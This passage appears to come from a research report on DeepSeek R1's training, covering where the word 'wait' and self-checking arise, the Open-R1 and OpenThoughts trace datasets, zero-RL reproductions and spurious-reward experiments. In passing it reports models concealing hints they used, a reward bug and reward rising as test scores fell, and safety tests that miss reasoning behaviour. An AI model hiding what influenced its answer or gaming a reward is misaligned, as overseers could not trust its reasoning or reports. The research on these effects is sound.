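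The ten-word count is weaker evidence than it seems because DeepSeek did not adjust it for response length, as Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *Inherited, Not Invented*. When Liu and colleagues gave V3-Base and R1-Zero the same 500 problems from MATH, the average correct response grew about eightfold, from 621 characters to 4,965, as did the average incorrect one, from 1,039 to 8,206. A response eight times as long would contain about eight times as many uses of "but" if the model used the word at the same rate, so length alone could account for a five- to sevenfold rise. This comparison is rough because DeepSeek doesn't specify which responses it counted.

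Kou and colleagues counted the same ten words in an RL run on Olmo 3, this time adjusting for length. The rate rose from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 tokens, which is less than double.

Length is a less convincing explanation for "wait", since a word that was almost absent would still be rare after an eightfold increase. But the curve for "wait" shows that R1-Zero learned a good deal without the word. DeepSeek reports that accuracy on the easier MATH problems, levels 1 to 3 out of 5, quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. "Wait" was still nearly absent when accuracy reached that range. If the word contributed to R1-Zero's accuracy on MATH, it probably did so on the harder problems, where accuracy kept improving for longer.

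### The change in the length limit

R1-Zero began using "wait" frequently around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. The company does not discuss the coincidence. The new limit could explain part of the rise but not all of it, because R1-Zero was already using the word occasionally more than 1,000 steps earlier.

Doubling the length limit may have raised the count of "wait" without any change in the model's weights. The limit doesn't affect what the model writes until the program cuts the response off. When DeepSeek doubled it, the longest responses could continue, and every "wait" in the additional text would have added to the total.

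The limit could also have changed what the model learned. Rechecking makes responses longer, so if DeepSeek's program scored cut-off responses as wrong, the old limit may have discouraged rechecking on the hardest problems. Training could reward rechecking on those problems once DeepSeek raised the limit. R1-Zero would then really have learned to recheck more, but the higher limit would have been the cause.

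With saved checkpoints, researchers could test whether the limit affected only the count. They could give the checkpoints from steps 8,000 and 9,000 the same questions with the same limit, then count "wait" per 1,000 tokens. If the rates were equal, the rise between those steps would come from longer responses. If the later checkpoint had a higher rate, its weights must have changed. If DeepSeek saved the responses generated during training, it could run a similar test without the checkpoints by counting "wait" only in the first 8,000 tokens of each response, which neither limit affects.

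The researcher would also have to keep the sampling temperature fixed. Kou and colleagues found that the final checkpoint of the Olmo 3 run wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 but 76.5 times at 0.6. At the lower temperature, 29% of its responses reached the length limit.

Checkpoints alone would not show why the weights had changed. To find out, researchers would have to resume training from step 8,200 with the old limit and compare the result with R1-Zero. They would also need the RL code and the questions.

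Kou and colleagues ran a control of this kind on a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait," and then trained it with GRPO. The fine-tuned model wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of RL, the word did not appear once in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward, so the limit might have eliminated the word by penalising long responses. But the word also disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so the limit is an unlikely cause in that model.

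### Reflection in base models

Other researchers have asked whether V3-Base could already reflect before any RL. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own machines, using R1-Zero's template and the 500 MATH problems. In a response about Pascal's triangle, the model breaks off with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula for the number of elements in the first n rows. In another, it finds that an equation has no valid solution and returns to the conditions of the problem. A third response uses "Aha!" to introduce a useful identity rather than a correction.

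To go beyond examples, Liu and colleagues combined a keyword search with GPT-4o-mini's judgement. They found a fair amount of self-reflection in V3-Base and more in R1-Zero. They counted a question if at least one of eight responses to it contained reflection, so the result shows that V3-Base can reflect, not that it usually does. They left "wait" out of the keyword search because it produced too many false positives. They therefore give no rate of "wait" for V3-Base, which would be the most useful figure to compare with DeepSeek's curve.

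Liu and colleagues also tested whether R1-Zero's responses were more accurate when they contained reflection. They sampled 100 responses to each question in a set and compared those with reflection to those without. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Rechecking may still help, because if R1-Zero rechecks mainly when an attempt is going badly, equal accuracy could mean that rechecking corrected some of those attempts.

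*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites an earlier report of self-reflection at epoch 0, the start of training, and concludes that reflection alone cannot define an aha moment.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested which previously learned habits allow RL to improve a model. Kou and colleagues cite this study as evidence that reflection is present in the pretrained Qwen2.5 models before RL, though not always visible.

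An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much earlier training can matter. They applied RL to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| With further pretraining on mathematical text | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| With additional pretraining on questions joined to their answers | 0.1 | 20.7 |

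The version with the lowest score before RL had the highest score afterwards. A base model can evidently have learned something useful that doesn't show in its first responses. The near absence of "wait" early in R1-Zero's training is therefore poor evidence that V3-Base had not learned to recheck its work.

### Where other models got the word "wait"

Kou and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on where models' use of "wait" comes from. They collected 120 released or final models, traced how developers had trained them, and measured how often they wrote the word, mostly in answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They treated the word as absent if a model used it less than once per 20,000 tokens.

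They examined 18 runs of zero-RL, which is RL applied directly to a base model, as in R1-Zero. The runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families that hardly ever wrote "wait". In 17 of the 18 runs, use of the word stayed below the threshold, while accuracy across the runs rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. The table compares some of these runs with models trained in other ways.

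| Model | Training step | MATH-500 before and after (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9 → 76.0 | Under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2 → 79.0 | Under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1's distilled Qwen model, 32B | Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 35.8 → 89.5 | Under 0.01 → 3.25 |
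| Olmo 3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Zero-RL | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | Zero-RL | 65.8 → 76.4 | 4.95 → 6.62 |

Part of Open-Reasoner-Zero's gain comes from a prompt template that gave its base model an unusually low score. Even so, the finished model wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Such models may use other words when they recheck their work, but "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait" in Kou and colleagues' training runs on Qwen2.5-Math. Almost all the sentence openings they tracked as possible signs of revision were "however".

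The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after RL the word appeared 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect the word was latent in the base model because Alibaba used more reasoning and synthetic data in one stage of Qwen3's pretraining. They can't confirm this, since it isn't clear whether that data included reasoning traces. Their own RL run from the same base model ended at only 0.03 times per 1,000 tokens.

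Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had a much more consistent effect. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on traces, starting from base models that didn't use the word, and 13 of them adopted it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, used it only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens but opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps" extremely often.

Because Olmo 3 is fully open, Kou and colleagues could track how often "wait" appeared over the course of a single model's training. The word was nearly absent throughout the main part of pretraining but became common during mid-training, a later stage with more selective data, which in this case included reasoning traces. Zero-RL then multiplied its frequency, which peaked at 17 per 1,000 tokens at step 1,900. On one problem, a response from the base model contained the word 10 times and one from the final model 36 times, although the second response was only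 about a quarter longer.

RL doesn't always make a model use a word more often than its base did. Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base with their own version of GRPO, without a KL penalty. After 400 steps, "wait" was 0.81 times as frequent as in the base, compared with 1.58 times at the same step of the developers' run. With a KL weight of 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, the ratio was 0.97. The RL recipe therefore influences how often a model uses the word, though the data may determine whether it uses the word at all.

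### A word and a behaviour

This evidence is mostly observational, as Kou and colleagues acknowledge. The models they compare differ in their data and training recipes as well as in their use of "wait". For Olmo 3, they can tell that the word appeared during mid-training but can't identify the examples that introduced it. The experiment in which RL removed the word from a fine-tuned model is causal, but that model has only 1.5 billion weights.

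They also tracked the word "wait" rather than self-correction itself, and either can occur without the other. A panel of human experts examined 27 uses of the word by Olmo 3 after mid-training and judged only 15 reflective. The final zero-RL model sometimes used it to restate a value that was already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

To find out what "wait" indicates, Kou and colleagues had the Olmo 3 checkpoints continue partial solutions, some correct and some with an inserted arithmetic error. The base model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. After zero-RL, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The final model therefore responded to errors more often but also raised more false alarms. A monitor that treats "wait" as a sign of doubt would have to be calibrated separately for each model, and even each checkpoint.

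Self-correction is difficult to measure. Kou and colleagues had two language models judge whether sentences from the Olmo 3 run revised an earlier step, and compared their verdicts with experts' labels on 60 sentences. Based on the experts' labels, weighted to represent all the sentences, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% before RL to 15.9% near the end. Based on one model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. The other model found a rise, as the experts did. Sixty sentences is a small sample, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust a curve of "self-correction during training" that relies on a single automated judge.

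### What this implies for R1-Zero and R1

Kou and colleagues found that frequent use of "wait" began with training data in nearly every model whose history they could trace. R1-Zero's use of the word therefore more likely originated in V3-Base than in RL. Liu and colleagues' example from V3-Base supports this, as does DeepSeek's statement that the pretraining corpus contained a lot of reasoning.

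However, R1-Zero does not fit the pattern of Olmo 3 well. Olmo 3's base already wrote "wait" about five times per 1,000 tokens, and RL increased that rate, while R1-Zero almost never used the word at first. V3-Base is also unlikely to have learned from the traces of models like o1, since DeepSeek gives its knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. If V3-Base used the word less than once in 20,000 tokens, R1-Zero would belong with the 18 runs that started without it and would be another exception among them.

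Anyone with enough computing power could check this now, because V3-Base is public. Its responses in Liu and colleagues' test averaged roughly 600 to 1,000 characters, or perhaps 200 tokens. If the model used "wait" at the threshold rate, eight responses to each of 500 questions would contain about 40 uses, enough to tell whether its actual rate is clearly above or below the threshold.

R1-Zero may also have behaved differently because of its scale. The zero-RL runs in the study used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. The runs that Kou and colleagues trained themselves lasted 400 steps, while R1-Zero began using "wait" occasionally only at about step 4,000. Steps differ in size between projects, but a word that appears late in a long run could easily be missing from a short one. Kou and colleagues also mention a report that self-verification emerged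 during zero-RL in a trillion-parameter model, but that report did not measure how often the base model wrote "wait".

A high rate in V3-Base would make it hard to argue that RL introduced the word. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because RL might have amplified a rare habit or created a new one that used an existing word. R1-Zero's checkpoints would help distinguish these cases. A researcher could insert errors into solutions, as Kou and colleagues did, and find the training step at which the model began to correct them. If it corrected errors long before it wrote "wait", the word's sudden increase after step 8,000 would reflect a change in vocabulary more than the start of self-correction.

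For R1, the model most people use, imitation is the more likely source of "wait". R1 inherited no weights from R1-Zero, and DeepSeek fine-tuned it on traces selected partly for reflection and verification. Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples alone raised the 32-billion-weight Qwen model's use of "wait" from almost none to more than three per 1,000 tokens. RL after fine-tuning may have added little. In Olmo 3 Think, a version of Olmo 3 that was fine-tuned before RL, the rate rose only from 3.9 to 4.5 during RL.

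## Open-R1 and the datasets generated from R1

DeepSeek did not release the 800,000 training examples from which its distilled Qwen model learned to write "wait". But R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can generate new reasoning traces with R1 and fine-tune another model on them. Hugging Face began doing this about a week after R1's release as part of Open-R1, a project to rebuild the parts DeepSeek had withheld.

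### The plan

In the launch post for Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, the team asked how DeepSeek had collected its reasoning data, which training settings worked best for models of different sizes, and how much data and computing power such training needed. Elie Bakouch, one of the project's engineers, also pointed to the missing intermediate models, in TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025). The team planned three steps:

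1. Generate a reasoning dataset with R1 and use it to replicate DeepSeek's distilled models.
2. Repeat the zero-RL run behind R1-Zero, which would require new questions in mathematics, reasoning and code.
3. Take a base model through the whole sequence of fine-tuning and RL.

Step 1 could only produce a substitute for DeepSeek's data, because the traces would come from the finished R1 and not from Dev2 and V3. Steps 2 and 3 would have been more useful for causal research, because they would have given outsiders a complete training run whose questions, code and checkpoints they could inspect and change.

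### Checking the scores and building the tools

The team first tested whether DeepSeek's distilled models were as good as the company had reported. It published MATH-500 scores in the first update on Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, on 2 February 2025, and a second set in the README of the code repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025).

| Distilled model | DeepSeek's score (%) | First check (%) | Later check (%) |
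|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 83.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 92.8 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 93.9 | 94.2 | 94.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 94.3 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| Llama 8B | 89.1 | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| Llama 70B | 94.5 | 93.4 | 95.1 |

Some of the gaps were larger on AIME 2024. The 70-billion-weight Llama model, for example, scored 63.0%, where DeepSeek had reported 70.0%. Hugging Face thinks the number of answers sampled per question probably explains such differences, since AIME has only 30 problems and DeepSeek did not specify how many answers it sampled for each benchmark. The checks support DeepSeek's claims about what the released models can do, but they don't test its claims about how it trained them.

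The team also added a GRPO trainer to Hugging Face's TRL library. The user supplies the model, the questions and one or more reward functions. In the team's demonstration, the reward is highest for responses of about 20 characters. The trainer is useful for causal studies because a researcher can change the reward and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

Generating the traces was harder than the team had expected. R1 fits on 16 H100 chips, but its responses averaged about 6,000 tokens and filled the chips' memory so quickly that only eight requests could run at once. With 32 chips, the team could run 32. The team also stopped sending requests in batches, because the chips sat partly idle while the slowest response in each batch finished.

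### Three datasets of R1's traces

| Dataset | Released | Contents | Models fine-tuned on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math-220k | February 2025 | 220,000 mathematics problems with correct traces | OpenR1-Qwen-7B |
| CodeForces-CoTs | March 2025 | About 100,000 solutions to 10,000 programming-contest problems | OlympicCoder-7B and 32B |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | May 2025 | 350,000 verified traces in mathematics, code and science | OpenR1-Distill-7B |

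The second update on Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) describes a mathematics dataset for which R1, running on 512 chips, generated at least two solutions to each of 400,000 problems. At the reported rate of 15 to 25 solutions per chip per hour, the 800,000 solutions took about 32,000 to 53,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek reports a similar figure, 41,000 chip-hours, for training R1 on similar chips, so at least one outside organisation had enough compute for a run of that size.

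A rule-based checker accepted a solution as correct for 55% of the problems. The team then had a Llama model re-examine some of the rejected solutions, which recovered another 28,000 problems. An RL program that relied on the checker alone would probably have penalised good solutions to many of these problems.

The team limited each solution to 16,000 tokens and kept only problems that R1 had solved. The filtered dataset therefore contains few of R1's longest or least successful attempts, where habits such as giving up or guessing would be easiest to see. Hugging Face also released the unfiltered traces, which are more useful for studying those habits.

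Hugging Face says that OpenR1-Qwen-7B matches DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two tied at 40% on AIME 2025 and were one point apart on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 36.7% and DeepSeek's model scored 43.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

Automatic checking had a more serious problem with the programming dataset, because the contest site Codeforces publishes only its shorter test cases. In the third update on Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the team took seven of R1's solutions that had passed every public test and submitted them to the site. All seven failed, so RL on the public tests would have rewarded wrong programs.

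Even so, fine-tuning on the traces worked well. OlympicCoder-32B scored higher than R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A student model can beat its teacher on a narrow task, which is a reason not to treat the student as a small copy of R1.

The OlympicCoder models wrote a long trace before answering a contest problem, but they answered simple questions from outside programming, such as 1 + 1, immediately, like the Qwen chat models they were trained from. When the team began the response with the tag that opens a trace, the model produced long reasoning about 1 + 1, including whether the user might mean binary numbers.

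A harmful request is also outside programming, so a model fine-tuned on contest traces might refuse it as it did before fine-tuning, without producing a trace. A tester who did not insert the tag could conclude that the new training had left safety unchanged, even though the test had never triggered the reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled models insert the tag automatically.

### Did the copy match the original?

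OpenR1-Distill-7B is the closest public counterpart to one of DeepSeek's distilled models. According to its model card, Hugging Face fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 350,000 traces of Mixture-of-Thoughts for five passes, after extending the length of text the model could handle. DeepSeek had started from the same base model. Hugging Face published the data, settings and training logs, so other researchers can repeat this run, which they cannot do with DeepSeek's.

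Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) retested both models for a parallel project, OpenThoughts, in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*. The table shows both sets of results as percentages.

| Benchmark | OpenR1-Distill-7B, Hugging Face's test | DeepSeek's 7B, Hugging Face's test | OpenR1-Distill-7B, Guha and colleagues' test | DeepSeek's 7B, Guha and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 57.7 | 51.3 |
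| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 33.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.9 | 48.7 |

The two tests used different sets of LiveCodeBench problems, which may explain why the ranking is reversed. The GPQA result for DeepSeek's model is stranger, because the same weights scored 52.4% in one test and 33.2% in the other. DeepSeek reported 49.1%, so the low figure probably comes from that test's settings.

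Hugging Face's claim to have replicated the reasoning abilities of DeepSeek's model is reasonable for these subjects, but it doesn't extend to the model's other behavior. DeepSeek's training examples included general requests, a category that Mixture-of-Thoughts lacks. If DeepSeek's model learned how to refuse or how to discuss politics from those requests, OpenR1-Distill-7B had no equivalent examples to learn from.

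### Where steps 2 and 3 stopped

Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees for the Nature article, kept a public logbook, *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (2025), of the work on step 2. The aim was to match the 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained with zero-RL. The experiments he recorded used Qwen2.5-7B.

On 1 April 2025 Tunstall reported a serious bug in the reward. The program gave full marks to any response when it could not parse the reference answer, and it could not parse answers written as plain numbers, such as "6".

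Even with the reward fixed, standard GRPO was unstable, and responses grew uncontrollably long midway through training. Replacing the reference copy with the current model every 100 steps helped. DeepSeek had done the same every 400 steps for R1-Zero but did not publish this until September 2025, so Hugging Face had to find it by trial and error. Removing the KL penalty, which also removed the need for a reference copy, made training even more stable.

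Later, the model's reward kept rising while its scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 rose and then fell. Harder training questions reduced the decline, and in an early run with DAPO's questions both the reward and the test scores improved. Tunstall's last entry, on 11 April, ends with the work still well short of replicating R1-Zero.

The project made less progress on step 3. The March update mentions plans to combine rewards from several subjects and add reward models for general requests, which would have brought the project closer to R1's last training stage. In a talk on 7 May, *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models*, Tunstall (2025) still marked the step as work in progress. The project's collections page, which includes Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025), has a collection for step 1 and another called "Open R1-Zero Math", but none for step 3.

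The newest announcement in the README, from 26 May 2025, marks only step 1, copying R1's outputs, as complete. Hugging Face had not completed either of the two steps that would have recreated R1's training. The README still describes the project as a work in progress, but the published milestones ended after four months. Smaller changes to the code continued for some months. Skila's *huggingface/open-r1*, a third-party listing, dates the last one to 24 November 2025, though another tracker gives April 2026.

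### OpenThoughts

OpenThoughts focused on fine-tuning data from the start. Bespoke Labs, an AI company, launched it with university researchers to create open reasoning datasets and publish the methods for making them. The group collected R1's answers to 173,000 questions and kept 114,000 that passed verification. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reports that the group later released the full set too. A researcher can therefore train one model on the verified traces and another on a set that includes traces that failed verification.

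The project's main contribution to causal work is a series of more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In each, Guha and colleagues changed one step in making the data, produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The table shows some of the results for mathematics data, as average benchmark scores in each subject. In the baseline, R1 wrote the answers and the researchers selected among them at random.

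| Change to the mathematics data | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Science (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 63.7 | 14.8 | 46.7 | 41.1 |
| Remove non-English answers | 63.1 | 14.2 | 48.6 | 41.1 |
| Keep answers a GPT model verified | 61.4 | 13.1 | 48.3 | 40.0 |
| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 64.5 | 5.7 | 46.8 | 38.0 |
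| Replace R1 with QwQ-32B | 71.6 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 |

None of the filters beat random selection. Hugging Face had found something similar in a less controlled experiment that started from 200,000 mathematics traces. Early in training, the model trained only on traces whose answers two checkers accepted scored 72% on MATH-500, and the model trained on all the traces scored 61%. The gap shrank as training continued. Hugging Face's filtered datasets were also smaller, so its experiment could not separate the effect of removing errors from the effect of having less data. Guha and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the dataset size constant.

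Two of the filters resemble ones that DeepSeek used to remove traces with mixed languages and long paragraphs from R1's training examples. In the OpenThoughts experiment, removing long paragraphs left the mathematics score almost unchanged but cut the code score by more than half. A filter meant to make text readable can thus reduce coding ability. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek's filter harmed R1, which also learned from many code examples. The experiment also can't show what the language filter did to R1, because Guha and colleagues filtered traces from the finished R1, while DeepSeek filtered traces from Dev2.

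The last row of the table shows that a stronger model does not always generate better training data. R1 outperforms QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a test based on an Indian entrance exam. Yet models trained on QwQ's answers did better overall. Guha and colleagues therefore used QwQ to generate OpenThoughts3, their final dataset of 1.2 million examples, so it contains QwQ's reasoning instead of R1's.

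The model trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% on 12 benchmarks, against 42.9% for DeepSeek's 7B model. Part of this lead depends on the doubtful GPQA score of 33.2%. The gains did not carry over to tasks in which a model acts over many steps, such as repairing software. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that on a set of benchmarks for such tasks, OpenThinker3-7B averaged 0.6% and DeepSeek's 7B model 0.5%. Researchers would need other models to study how R1-style reasoning affects the way agents behave.

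### What experiments on copied traces can explain

The benchmarks in these comparisons measure ability, so they don't show how the traces affected a model's safety. The hint tests by Chua and Evans provide one relevant measurement. After DeepSeek fine-tuned a Llama model on its 800,000 examples, the rate at which the model admitted being influenced by a hint rose sharply, but the tests don't show which examples were responsible.

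Researchers can use traces generated from R1 to test whether a new model learns to acknowledge hints from explicit examples or from long reasoning alone. They could give R1 thousands of questions with hints and separate the traces that acknowledge using the hint from those that conceal it. They could then fine-tune one copy of a chat model on the first set, another on the second, and a third on ordinary mathematics traces of the same length. If the third copy also began to acknowledge hints, long reasoning alone would be enough to produce the habit. If only the first did, the habit would depend on explicit examples.

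In Young's study, R1 acknowledged hints considerably more often than QwQ-32B. Researchers could also test whether this difference carries over to students by training one copy of a model on R1's answers and another on QwQ's answers to the same questions.

Public data could also help narrow down the source of the political biases that CrowdStrike found. OpenR1-Distill-7B and DeepSeek's 7B model share a base model but were trained on different examples. If both wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned Tibet and their base model did not, ordinary mathematics, code and science traces would be enough to transmit the bias. If only DeepSeek's model wrote worse code, the general examples in its training data would be the most likely source, although the two datasets also differ in size and filtering.

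All of these experiments would show how a habit passes from R1's text into another model, but not how R1 acquired it. Suppose two versions of R1 wrote exactly the same text, but one had learned to recheck its work through RL and the other from traces that annotators had edited. Fine-tuning on either version's text would teach a new model to recheck, so researchers could not tell from the text or the new model's behaviour how R1 had learned to do so. More traces would not help, because R1's training affects them only through its final weights, which researchers already have.

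R1 itself learned much of its style by fine-tuning on traces. These experiments imitate that stage of its training, so they are the best public evidence on how it might have worked. If removing a certain kind of trace always removed a habit from the new models, we could reasonably suspect that similar traces gave R1 the habit. But R1 learned from traces by Dev2 and V3, which may have contained different habits. Even if the suspicion were correct, we still would not know why Dev2 or V3 wrote that way.

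The spread of R1's traces has also made the question harder to study in other models. By May 2025, Tunstall had counted more than 1,000 public reasoning datasets. When a later model rechecks its work or doesn't mention a hint it used, as R1 does, it may have learned this from R1's text, directly or through another model. To test whether RL can produce such a habit without examples, researchers therefore need a base model whose earlier training data they can check for reasoning traces.

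## Repeating the reinforcement learning on other base models

Several groups repeated the reinforcement learning on other base models instead of training on R1's outputs. Like DeepSeek with R1-Zero, they rewarded correct answers, but they used their own questions and code, so they could change one part of the setup and train again. Their results apply to R1-Zero only to the extent that the smaller models they used, which came from other companies, resemble V3-Base.

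### Three open reproductions

| | TinyZero | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | One with 3 billion weights | Ten from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math families, 0.5 to 32 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 32 billion weights |
| Questions | Countdown puzzles and multiplication | About 8,000 mathematics problems per model | 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems |
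| Method | RL in the verl framework | GRPO without division by answer length | PPO without a KL penalty |
| Released | Code, experiment log | Code, data, trained models | Code, settings, data, trained models |

*TinyZero*, the cheapest replication, used RL to train a model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. According to the project's README, the model developed self-verification and search on its own, and anyone could reproduce this for less than $30. But a model can hardly solve Countdown without trying combinations and checking the total, so the result is weak evidence that RL on ordinary mathematics would produce the same habits.

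*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covered the widest range of base models. Zeng and colleagues posted a first version on 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release, and said they had developed many of the experiments before R1 came out. They took their questions from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for format.

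Accuracy rose on all ten base models. Responses grew longer on all but Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens of text. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4o label behaviours such as verification (checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning a failed approach). The table shows six of the models.

| Base model | Average on six mathematics benchmarks, before and after (%) | Checking behaviour during RL |
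|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | Stayed rare |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | Rose three- to fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | Rose three- to fourfold |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | Rose from almost none to about half of responses |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | Common from the start, little change |

Of R1-Zero's best-known features, rising accuracy reappeared on every base model and longer responses on almost every one, but self-checking increased on only some. Longer responses didn't always indicate better reasoning, since Mistral-7B's extra text was incoherent and mixed several languages.

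Mistral-Small-24B is the closest parallel to DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero. After RL, it would substitute a solution back into the original expression, find that the solution failed and write "let's try another possibility". But Kou and colleagues found that it almost never writes "wait". Zeng and colleagues relied on one automated judge, so it is uncertain how much more often the model rechecks its work than it did before RL.

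Some of the differences between base models in the table may also come from the questions used in training. Zeng and colleagues trained the weaker models on easy questions, and most of the Qwen models and Mistral-Small-24B on hard ones. When they trained Mistral-7B on hard questions, its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate.

Another of their experiments is relevant to DeepSeek's decision to skip fine-tuning for R1-Zero. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general chat dataset for different lengths of time, then applied the same RL. The model averaged 49.6% without fine-tuning and 34.0% with 4,000 steps of it. Fine-tuning on short mathematical solutions also made verification and backtracking rarer after RL. These results support DeepSeek's suspicion that ordinary human examples can limit what RL achieves. They don't show that R1's cold-start data had this effect, since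 those traces were long and already contained reflection.

DeepSeek had applied zero-RL to Qwen2.5-32B, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to match the resulting model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. Some of their questions came from Open-R1's collection of R1 traces, but they trained only on questions and reference answers.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek's zero-RL model, 32B (%) | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B (%) |
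|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 55.5 |

The scores are practically equal. Hu and colleagues emphasise that they needed only a tenth of the training steps, but their steps were larger. Each used 8,192 responses (64 to each of 128 questions), while each of DeepSeek's used 512. Their model generated about 9.8 million responses over 1,200 steps, compared with about 5.1 million in 10,000 of DeepSeek's steps.

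The run does show that GRPO, a KL penalty and a format reward are all unnecessary for reaching DeepSeek's scores from this base model. It also changed suddenly around step 680, when the reward and response length both began to rise faster. Hu and colleagues saw more pronounced reflection in the responses afterwards, but they didn't know what caused these changes.

Neither paper lists intermediate checkpoints among its releases. But another researcher could use the code, data and settings to repeat the run and save checkpoints before and after step 680. Outsiders can't do this for the rise in R1-Zero's use of "wait" around step 8,200 of its training.

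### Training with random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewarding correct answers teaches a model to reason, as these runs suggest. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under each of a series of progressively less informative reward rules, keeping everything else the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

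| Reward | When a response earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Its answer matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Its answer matched a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half the time, regardless of content | 21.4 |
| Format | It put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

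Random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The effect depended heavily on the base model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved when the reward favoured wrong answers, while Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse under random and wrong rewards. The two OLMo 2 models improved substantially only when the rewards were correct.

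Shao and colleagues suspected that RL was bringing out a way of reasoning that Qwen had learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its responses, although it can't run the code. Before RL, it did so in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, and those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. RL with each spurious reward raised the share of responses containing code to about 90% or more. Accuracy also rose when the researchers encouraged code directly, through the prompt or the reward. This is good evidence that writing code helps this model, but it doesn't explain why random rewards would favour code.

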